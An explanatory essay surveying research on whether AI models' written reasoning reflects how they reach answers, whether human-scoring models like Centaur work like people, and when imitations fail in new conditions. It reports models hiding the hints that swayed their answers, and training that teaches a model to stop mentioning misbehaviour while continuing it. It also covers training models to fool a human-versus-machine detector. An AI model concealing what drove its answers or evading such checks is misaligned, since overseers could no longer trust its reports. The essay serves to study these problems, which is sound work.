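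Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size was a poor guide to its rate, but the kind of hint made a large difference:

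| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of Young's hints, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the studies may have counted different things as acknowledgment. A second way of judging the same responses in Young's data raised the overall rate to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent.

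Many products show users only the final reply. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models from the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families with seven models that don't produce a long chain of reasoning, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The reasoning models mentioned the cue that had swayed their answers more often than the other seven, which rarely did.

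*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into models' chains of reasoning, and the answers changed accordingly. As in the choice-blindness experiment, the experimenters knew the real cause because they had supplied it. DeepSeek-R1's own accounts of its answers usually left out this influence, disclosing it in 35.3 per cent of cases when the inserted thought was plausible and in 5.1 per cent when it was extreme.

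### When written steps do real work

Researchers can test whether a written step contributes to an answer by altering it. Suppose someone adding the numbers from 1 to 100 writes the running total 1,275 after reaching 50, and we change it to 1,375. If the person continues from the number on the page, the final answer will be 5,150. If the person is using the formula and writing the totals for show, it will still be 5,050.

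Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this kind of test on three small models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. With Gemma, the error carried through to the final answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on general knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning tasks. Gemma's accuracy without interference fell in the same order, from 86.5 to 74.8 to 57.9 per cent. Its answers therefore depended more on what it had written for the kinds of problem it solved less reliably.

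This comparison varies both the difficulty and the kind of error, because the school problems had altered numbers and the others had misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems too, and the error carried through in 64.5 per cent of cases. Misleading statements in the same kind of problem carried through in only 18.6 per cent. The altered numbers are better evidence that a model uses its written steps to reach an answer, because a model that carries a wrong number through a calculation is using that number, while one that accepts a sentence declaring that the answer is B may only be deferring to a confident claim.

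Llama showed the same pattern as Gemma, with higher error rates. The DeepSeek model carried fewer errors through and, by the researchers' count, corrected more of them. To correct a mistake in its written steps, a model still has to use those steps in some way. The exact rates are uncertain. Two people who checked a random sample of Gemma's responses found that the error had carried through in 24 per cent of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. They still found more of these errors in the hard cases than on the easier questions.

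Jia and Mu measured whether the written reasoning constrains the answer, not whether it describes the computation inside the model. On an easy problem, a model's answer could be independent of its written steps even if those steps correctly described its internal method.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied when the answer first becomes available inside two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. To predict the final answer partway through the reasoning, they trained a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity), made the model answer immediately, and had another model read the text written so far. On questions that mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right long before the text showed any conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance. Their accuracy then rose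 at almost the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, and at less similar rates for GPT-OSS-120B.

Much of the text on the easier questions was therefore not needed to reach the answer. Stopping once the probe's confidence was high cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions, with similar accuracy, but by only 30 per cent on the science questions. Some of the text did reflect how the answer was reached, since passages that backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the likely answer.

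A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used probes to read the carries in addition problems from the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B. If the model used what the probes detected, replacing that activity with activity from a problem with the opposite carry should change one digit of the answer. One method of making the swap produced the expected answer in at most 12.5 per cent of cases, and another never did. Boppana and colleagues' conclusion is safer because, in addition to the probe results, they found that the models could give the answer early when forced to.

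Some newer methods replace written steps with internal states that people can't read, which makes it even harder to know what the steps contribute. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) cites audits in which models did just as well when they bypassed these states, so a high score doesn't show that the states contributed to the answer.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

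Developers can reward a model for correct final answers (outcome-based training) or for each correct step (process-based training). The difference matters when bad reasoning leads to a right answer. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. An outcome-based reward gives full marks for this, while a process-based reward penalises the crossing out.

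In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. Both produced similar error rates in the final answers, but getting the steps right required feedback on the steps, or feedback from a model that had learned to imitate it. In their best results, the error rate for final answers fell from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent, and the share of solutions with faulty reasoning, among those with a correct final answer, fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. The written mathematics improved, and a reader can check it without knowing how it was produced, but this did not establish that the models reached their answers by the written steps.

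Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers. Such rewards can make written steps more useful even though nobody grades the steps. Dalton compared three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, the last of which was trained this way. Only the last version was significantly more accurate at addition when it wrote out its steps. Its accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points, but this gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. All three versions also did better when they completed problems from steps the last version had written.

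Reasoning steps can be more useful without being more complete. Young reports that outcome-based training by Chen and colleagues led models to exploit hints more often, but the models mentioned those hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

Rewarding each step doesn't solve this problem, because the grader sees only the text, and two internal processes that produce the same text earn the same reward. Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 would already get full marks, so rewarding it wouldn't train Claude to actually carry the 1. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes step-by-step rewards as a finer check on the written trace, not on the activity behind it. It cites work showing that grading the reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning misbehaviour while continuing it, and proposes scoring how a system behaves throughout a task instead. In 2026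 developers themselves reported that written reasoning had become a less reliable guide to how their models reach answers.

Step-by-step rewards can still improve the process itself when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps. If a model calculates each running total from the last one it wrote, training it to write correct totals also improves the calculation.

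## Do AI systems that score like people work like people?

AI systems can match people's scores on many psychological tests without working in the same way. The evidence comes from how the AI systems do the tests, such as the order in which they click on pictures or what they choose after losing money. Psychologists have long used such details to study how people think. Researchers now use them to tell machines from people, and to ask whether a model that predicts human choices can also explain those choices.

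### Thirty short tasks

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared results from 97 people with results from 50 runs each of three AI agents, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the 30 tasks were classic psychology tasks shortened to at most ten trials, such as repeating a string of digits or naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. For each task, they recorded one overall score and several process features, which are measurable signs of how the person or agent did the task.

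On 13 of the tasks, the scores of the people and the agents did not differ significantly. The team measured each gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If people turn over 6 tiles on average with a standard deviation of 2, and a program turns over 7, then d is 0.5. The median gap was 0.08 on those 13 tasks and 1.29 on the other 17.

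The team then trained a classifier on each task to tell people from agents. Its success is given by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose the classifier gives three people ratings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two agents ratings of 0.6 and 0.2. The person has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The average results were:

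| Tasks | AUC using scores | AUC using process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matching scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 with different scores | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The classifier had several features but only one score to use, and more measurements usually help. But uninformative features would not have separated people from agents in runs the classifier had never seen, so the features contain information that the scores lack.

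One task was the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. In one version, the solver picks every picture of a given object from a grid. In another, the grid divides a single image into tiles, and the solver picks every tile that contains part of the object. People and agents did equally well, but their patterns of clicks differed. For example, one solver might work along each row in turn while another jumps around the grid. Both select the same tiles, but they differ in how often they change row or column.

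In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and win or lose money on each card. Decks A and B are riskier than C and D. Two imaginary players might choose as follows:

| Player | Ten choices, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A A B B C C C D D D |
| 2 | C A D B C D A C B D |

Player 1 chooses each deck as often as player 2 does, so they would finish with the same balance if each deck paid a fixed amount. But player 1 repeats the previous choice six times out of nine, while player 2 never does. Player 1 also goes from one safe choice in the first five to five in the last five, while player 2 makes three in each half. Rmus and colleagues call the tendency to repeat a choice stickiness and the change in safe choices over time learning slope. They also measured how often players stayed with a deck after a win and left it after a loss.

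### Are the differences really differences in process?

The features are also outputs, recorded in more detail than the scores. The team did not look inside the models. A player's ten choices give more detail than the final balance, much as a list of button presses on Milner's vending machines gives more detail than a list of sales. If two systems receive the same inputs and their more detailed records consistently differ, the systems work differently at some level of detail.

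However, the agents' inputs differed slightly from people's. For each trial, an agent received a screenshot and replied with a line of text, which software turned into a click or a key press. Features such as how smoothly the cursor moves therefore partly reflect this setup. In a test of visual memory, people saw coloured squares flash up and disappear. The agents' prompt refers to one image of the squares and another of the empty canvas, so an agent that could see both images at once did not need to remember the squares.

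The instructions differed as well. In the Information Sampling Task, players turn over tiles to find out which of two rows has the higher numbers. People read that they would lose points for each tile they turned over, but the sample prompt for the agents doesn't mention a penalty. Unless the screen made the penalty clear, it was sensible for an agent to turn over every tile. In a task about choosing between money now and more money later, people read that there were no right or wrong answers, while the agents' prompt included an instruction to reason about the trade-off.

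Rathkopf and Millière, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, warn that incidental features of a test can hide what a language model is able to do. Such features can also distort how the model appears to do it. One way to check for this would be to have people do the tasks from screenshots and type their actions. Rathkopf and Millière also warn against dismissing a strategy as incompetent because people don't use it, and the comparison doesn't show that the agents' ways of doing the tasks were worse.

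The interface probably doesn't explain all the differences between the models and people. Picking a deck of cards requires no skill with a mouse, yet on the Iowa Gambling Task the average d across the features was 3.32 for Claude and 1.91 for GPT-5. Gemini was much closer to people, at 0.56. The models don't seem to share a single "machine" way of doing these tasks, since their order changed from task to task. Claude was the closest to people when players had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and GPT-5 was the closest when they turned over tiles.

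Rmus and colleagues conclude that process equivalence is independent of output equivalence. Their results support only the weaker claim that systems with the same scores can differ in process. Newer models have replaced all three agents, so the exact distances may be out of date. The 97 people came from a single recruitment site, and other groups might behave differently.

### Training a model to take human-like steps

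If process features distinguish machines from people, developers can train machines to imitate those features. Rmus and colleagues tried this on three tasks that they could present as text: the Iowa Gambling Task, the card-sorting task and the Information Sampling Task. They measured each model's distance from people as the average d across process features. They also trained a classifier on data from people and ordinary language models, then counted how many of each model's runs it labeled as human.

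Claude's average distance was 1.65, GPT-5's was 1.36 and Gemini's was 1.07. The classifier classified none of Claude's or Gemini's runs as human, and 7.6 per cent of GPT-5's. Qwen2.5, a far smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, was closer to people than any of them, at 0.86, so more capable models are not necessarily more human-like. Centaur, a language model trained on millions of choices from psychological experiments, was closer still, at 0.44, and 44 per cent of its runs were classified as human.

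The team then trained five models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. One was to train a model to predict each choice that people made. The other added a penalty whenever the model's process features differed from the human average:

penalty = sum over features of weight × ((model's value − human average) / human standard deviation)²

Suppose a model picks decks A to D with probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. Its rate of safe choices is 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. If people average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the weight is 1, this feature adds a penalty of 1.

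On the features used in training, the penalty cut the average distance from 0.40 to 0.22. This is less impressive than it looks, because each term in the penalty is almost the square of Cohen's d. The models did well on the measure that they had learned to minimise. Tests on other features and other tasks are more informative:

| Test | Trained on choices: distance | Runs taken for human | Trained on features too: distance | Runs taken for human |
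|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, features used in training | 0.40 | 42% | 0.22 | 66% |
| Same task, features left out of training | 0.38 | 34% | 0.36 | 39% |
| Different task | 0.62 | 17% | 0.66 | 20% |

Most of the advantage disappeared on the left-out features, and almost all of it disappeared on different tasks. At two of the five model sizes, models trained on some features were even further from people on the left-out features than models trained on choices alone. At 7 billion parameters, the distance was 0.52 after training on some features and 0.23 after training on choices alone. The models had learned to reproduce particular signs of a human process, but not the process itself.

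The classifier labelled 90.5 per cent of runs by the largest feature-trained model as human, so a fixed list of process features may stop detecting machines once someone trains a model on it. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually. The feature-trained models' failure on other tasks supports this, but each had learned only one task, and a model trained on many might cope better. Three of the four authors have a commercial interest in the approach because they work for Proof of Human, a company whose business is telling people from machines. They did, however, report how easily training on the features defeats it.

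### Centaur

Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, who co-wrote that study, also helped to create Centaur. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe building it from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice from everything that came before it in the session. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

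Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. A model's score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. Tossing a coin between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64 per cent for the person's choice. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58 (56 per cent), and specialised models from cognitive science averaged 0.56 (57 per cent). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

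Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments outside its training data. It was trained on a gambling task about spaceships, and it predicted people's choices in a version about magic carpets. It was trained on tasks with two slot machines but none with three, and it beat a specialised model on a three-machine task (0.42 against 0.98). On logic questions based on a law school entrance exam, it scored 1.65 and Llama scored 1.92. But if every response was a choice among five options, giving them equal probabilities would score 1.61, so beating Llama doesn't show that Centaur predicted these answers well.

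In these tests, Centaur had access to each person's earlier choices. In a harder test, the team made it play whole sessions by itself. On one gambling task, it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar extent. On another task, its simulated players showed the same mix of strategies as real ones. Some planned ahead, and others repeated choices that had been rewarded.

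The paper presents Centaur as a model that can "predict and simulate human behaviour", and leaves a unified theory of the mind to future work. The Helmholtz Association's *Marcel Binz*, a publicity profile of the lead author, goes further and describes Centaur as an AI that "thinks in ways similar to humans". That is a claim about process, but a close match between predicted and actual choices establishes only weak equivalence.

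The paper's most direct evidence about Centaur's internal workings comes from brain scans. Binz and colleagues used the model's internal activity to predict the brain activity of 94 people doing a gambling task, and Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's. But to link model activity to brain activity, they had to fit a separate statistical model for each person and brain region. Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that the brain and the model both track the same task, so their activity would be correlated even if they carried out the task differently.

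### Predicting choices without knowing the task

Much of Centaur's success may come from habits that have little to do with the task. Suppose someone repeats the previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A model that knows only this habit scores

−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50,

which is well below a coin toss and also below the specialised models' average of 0.56, although it contains nothing about decks, rewards or learning. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, report that Centaur beat the specialised models even when it received no task at all. When they removed the history of choices, it did worse than those models on some other tasks.

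In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had matched people best. When they removed the instructions, it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order always to output J. A model that followed the order would have predicted J every time and matched people badly, but Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

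The condition that left only the choices supports this conclusion best, because nothing in its input describes the task. The other two conditions kept the description of each trial, from which a reader could often work out the rules. In one task, for example, people accepted or rejected trees for a garden, and the transcript gives each tree's features, the key pressed and the points won or missed.

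The order to output J is also ambiguous for a model trained to predict people. If the transcript shows a participant pressing both I and J after reading the order, a good forecaster should conclude that this participant is ignoring it. The first few trials would be a better test, because the transcript doesn't yet show what the participant does. Centaur also did significantly better with the original instructions than in any altered condition, so it made some use of them. Liu and Ding add that their results don't rule out the general approach.

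Part of Centaur's lead may come from how the team fitted the specialised models. Each used a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from earlier in the session. This doesn't explain how Centaur behaved in sessions it played by itself, where it had no person's history to copy. But the paper reports such sessions for only three kinds of experiment.

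Binz defended Centaur when the paper came out, telling The New York Times (2025) that it must have picked up on something important in human cognition. He pointed to an experiment in which people predicted the moves of human players much better than those of an artificial player with similar statistics. Centaur showed the same pattern, with 64 per cent accuracy for human moves and 35 per cent for artificial ones. The result counts against the idea that the trained model would fit any behaviour equally well. But it doesn't show what Centaur learned, which could be patterns in people's moves rather than a human way of reasoning about them.

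### Can a model explain the mind without a mechanism?

Other critics argue that better predictions would not make Centaur a theory of the mind. According to *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), data support a claim only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues apply this standard to Centaur and argue that predicting most choices correctly does not show whether it reproduces the effects that psychologists use to choose between theories. They also report that simple changes to an experiment produce wildly implausible behaviour. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

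Orr and colleagues, several of whom study models of the mind built from explicit mechanisms, make the broader objection that Centaur "isn't even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too vague to test. A serious theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as people remembering a long list better than a short one or recalling events more easily as time passes. They argue that the method used to build Centaur could reproduce either pattern if the training data contained it. If Centaur had predicted badly, nobody would know whether to blame the data, the training or any of its 70 billion parameters, and no theory of the mind would have been refuted.

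This objection is stronger against the method than against the finished model. Once trained, Centaur makes definite predictions, and Bowers's team could show that some were wrong. But when Centaur makes a wrong prediction, psychologists can't tell from it which idea about the mind to give up.

Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. In one experiment, people saw colours on a screen and had to press a key for one colour but not for the other. Centaur received a written description in which a colour appeared and someone pressed X in 753 milliseconds. When it produces a reaction time, it is predicting the next piece of text, so the number doesn't measure how long the model took. Nobody had tested whether people given the text version would behave as participants did in the original experiment.

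In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) imagine a demon, named after Zenon Pylyshyn, that can perfectly describe any task, including the procedure used to carry it out. The demon finds that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments. The model receives the start of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues. On this view, the model's breadth is an illusion.

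The argument rests on a real difference between predicting a choice and making one. A chess teacher can predict a beginner's blunder without thinking like a beginner. But the demon's verdict depends on the level of detail. At a coarse enough level, everything people do in a laboratory is also one task, taking in sights and sounds and moving their muscles. Centaur might use different internal steps for a memory test and a gambling task, and researchers would have to examine its internal activity to find out.

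In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine has human-like mechanisms because it performs at a human level. They report that general-purpose language models, given only information about the task, fit human choices nearly as well as Centaur did on one well-known gambling task. They also report that models without Centaur's training can match brain activity about as well as Centaur does.

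The first of these results should be read with caution. The team estimated the probability that a model gave to each human choice by asking it for 150 answers, but at a setting that makes a model nearly always repeat its most likely answer. The estimates will therefore tend to be close to 0 or 1, even if the model's actual probabilities were not. They also covered only 300 decisions in a single task, whereas the main claim made for Centaur is that it predicts human choices across many tasks.

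Da Pelo and colleagues also propose a score for how plausible a model is as an account of the mind. Half of it depends on whether the model has the mechanisms a chosen theory requires, a quarter on how many kinds of ability it covers, and a quarter on how closely its accuracy, errors and timing match people's. A model that matched people perfectly in every area but had none of the required mechanisms would score about 0.5 out of 1. The score helps make a judgement explicit and compare models, but it can't show that mechanism matters, because that assumption is built into the weights.

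### Predictions as a goal, and models as stand-ins for people

A model can be useful without working like the thing it predicts. Musslick (2025) compares the hope for simulated participants to AlphaFold, a program that biologists use to predict a protein's final shape even though it doesn't simulate how the protein folds. Centaur is enough for someone who only needs to know what people will choose, as long as its predictions are right where they will be used. Orr and colleagues accept this, and suggest improving Centaur's predictions for practical uses such as medicine and disaster response.

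Accurate predictions can also help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to study how people choose between two products rated by four experts of varying reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted the choices better than the existing theories but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure of fit where lower is better.

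The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations. The new rule, a theory that anyone can read and test, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur. This method didn't require Centaur to work like a person, because the researchers used it only to find choices the first rule had missed, and they checked the new rule against human choices.

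This method depends on why Centaur's predictions are right. If Centaur predicts a choice from the person's earlier habits, a researcher who looks for the cause in the products will be misled. Testing Centaur without the person's earlier choices would help show whether its predictions come from those habits or from the products.

Binz and colleagues also propose using Centaur to plan experiments, such as by finding the design likely to produce the largest effect or estimating how many participants a study needs. Mistakes here do fairly little harm, because real people still take part in the study and their results can show that the forecast was wrong. Replacing people with simulated participants is riskier, because if the model is wrong about a new question, there will be no human data to correct it. The people in Centaur's training data came mostly from Western, educated and relatively rich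 societies, so its forecasts may not hold for anyone else.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies Centaur to how people understand computer code, and argues that predictive models can be a step toward explanatory ones. But researchers may be able to get good predictions without an opaque model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system that Rmus and others introduced in 2025. It uses a language model to write theories of people's choices as short programs, which matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by hand. Psychologists can read such a program line by line and design an experiment to test each step.

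## Will an imitation that matches now go on matching in new conditions?

An imitation will keep matching in new conditions only if whatever made it match is still present, and a long run of correct answers doesn't show whether that will be so.

When every pair of points on the edge of a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines divide the circle into regions. If no three lines cross at the same place, one point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8 and five give 16. The number doubles with each added point up to five, but six points give 31 regions rather than 32.

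When lines join every pair of points on a circle and no three lines cross at the same place, the circle starts as one region, and each line and each crossing adds one more. Six points have 15 lines and 15 crossings, which makes 31 regions. The doubling rule gives 2^(n−1) for n points, which is the number of ways to choose any number of items from a set of n − 1. The number of regions equals the number of ways to choose at most four items from that set. With five points the set has only four items, so the two counts are equal. With six points the set has five items, and the doubling rule gives 32 because it also counts the choice of all five. With ten points it gives 512 regions, but there are only 256.

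Someone who knew why the rule worked, and not just that it matched in five cases, could have predicted that it would fail at six points.

### "As if" models and the Lucas critique

Economists have argued about this problem since Milton Friedman's essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953). Critics had complained that economic theory assumes firms calculate the most profitable price and output, which real managers rarely do. Friedman replied that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. His best-known example is an expert billiard player. We can predict the player's shots by treating him as if he knew the equations of motion, judged every angle exactly and calculated at great speed, even though no player does this.

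Friedman also explained why the match should last. A billiard player who often missed the shots that the equations recommend would not be an expert, and a firm that strayed too far from maximum profit would eventually close. Competition therefore keeps behaviour close to the prediction, whatever people are thinking, but it takes time to work. If the player moves to a table with a slower cloth, a physicist can change one number in the equations, but the player needs some practice shots. Until the player has adjusted, the "as if" prediction will be wrong. Friedman accepted that a theory needs a statement of where it applies. For example, the formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

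In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described a case in which using a relation can destroy it. He was criticising the large forecasting models of the time, whose many equations economists had fitted to past data. Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, really follows the rule

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

because firms hire more people when prices rise faster than they expected. For decades inflation varies around 2 per cent, and everyone expects 2. An economist who ignores expectations will find that

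unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

fits every year perfectly. The government concludes that it can lower unemployment to 3 per cent by keeping inflation at 6.

| Year | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted by the fitted equation | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary past year | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Past year with a surprise | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| First year of the policy | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
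| Later years of the policy | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The policy lowers unemployment until people come to expect it. Unemployment then returns to its old level, but inflation is three times as high as before. Lucas accepted that the forecasting models did well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence of what would happen under a new policy.

Friedman had made much the same argument about inflation and unemployment in the 1960s, so the two positions are closer than they look. Both allow a model to be wrong about what people are thinking. Lucas argues that anyone who uses such a model to choose a policy has to ask whether the policy will change whatever made the model fit. How much it will change is a question of fact. If inflation rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent, people may not notice, and the fitted equation may keep working. Economists who include expectations in a model will also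 make bad predictions if they are wrong about how people form them.

### Weather models and the strongest storms

An imitation of the weather can fail when a storm is unlike any it has learned from, even though storms, unlike people, don't react to forecasts. Traditional weather models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI weather models are emulators, which learn to reproduce the outputs of another model or system without running its equations. FourCastNet, for example, learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to produce the next one. According to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, models of this kind match or beat the best physics-based models at ordinary forecasts of up to about two weeks, and are far faster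 and cheaper to run.

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data doesn't contain one. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by removing storms from the training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet on the weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the data without any period when a cyclone of Category 3 or above was active anywhere in the world. Others were trained without such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. They then tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, the top of the scale.

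The version trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast one. It did not extrapolate from the many weaker storms in its training data. The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did better, and the team's research group, envfluids, reports that the model showed promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another. Strong cyclones develop in much the same way in the Atlantic and the Pacific, so a model trained on those from either ocean has relevant examples for the other.

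Sun and colleagues found that all the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual overall score did not reveal errors on strong cyclones. Strong cyclones cover so little of the globe that large errors there barely change the average. If a model's error is 1 unit at 999 places and 10 units at the one place with a cyclone, its average error is 1.009 units, which is hard to distinguish from the average for a model with an error of 1 unit everywhere.

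Forecasters can deal with part of the problem by training the models on more storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a database of cyclones as well as general weather data. It predicted storms' paths as well as the best global models did more than a day later, and it predicted intensity better than specialised regional models. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have adopted it.

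The most recent comparison, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), is also favourable. It tests three leading models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 cyclones. The two AI models in operational use improved on the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This doesn't contradict the 2025 experiment, in which the model failed because strong storms had been removed from its training data. An AI model can forecast the kinds of cyclone in the record very well and still fail on one stronger than any in it.

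### Language models that imitate a stronger one

Developers can imitate a language model by training a weaker model on its answers. In early 2023, several open models made this way seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by building their own imitators, with up to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers compared the answers without knowing which model had written them, and rated around 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

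A test of factual questions gave a different result. ChatGPT scored 31 on it, and the imitators' scores depended on what they had learned from:

| Training on ChatGPT's outputs | Score of 7-billion-parameter model | Score of 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Conversations on many subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the models worse at the test, although it made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13 per cent of the time, the imitator 81 per cent, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83 per cent. In one example, the imitator's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's, from overview to summary, but was completely wrong.

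A model can pick up style from a modest number of examples because style is much the same from one answer to the next. Facts have to be learned separately, since learning who sang one song doesn't help with who sang another. The crowd workers mostly judged style, which the imitator had managed to copy. When Gudibande and colleagues trained imitators on the kind of question used in the test, the larger model gained 7 of the 11 points by which it had trailed ChatGPT.

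They also warned that better ways of collecting examples might change the result, and later work supports this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1, many of them with long worked solutions. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, solved 47 per cent. Imitation can therefore transfer much more than style if the imitator is capable enough and the examples are good. But mathematics was one of the main subjects of DeepSeek's examples, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do in subjects the examples hardly covered.

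### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, a law that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

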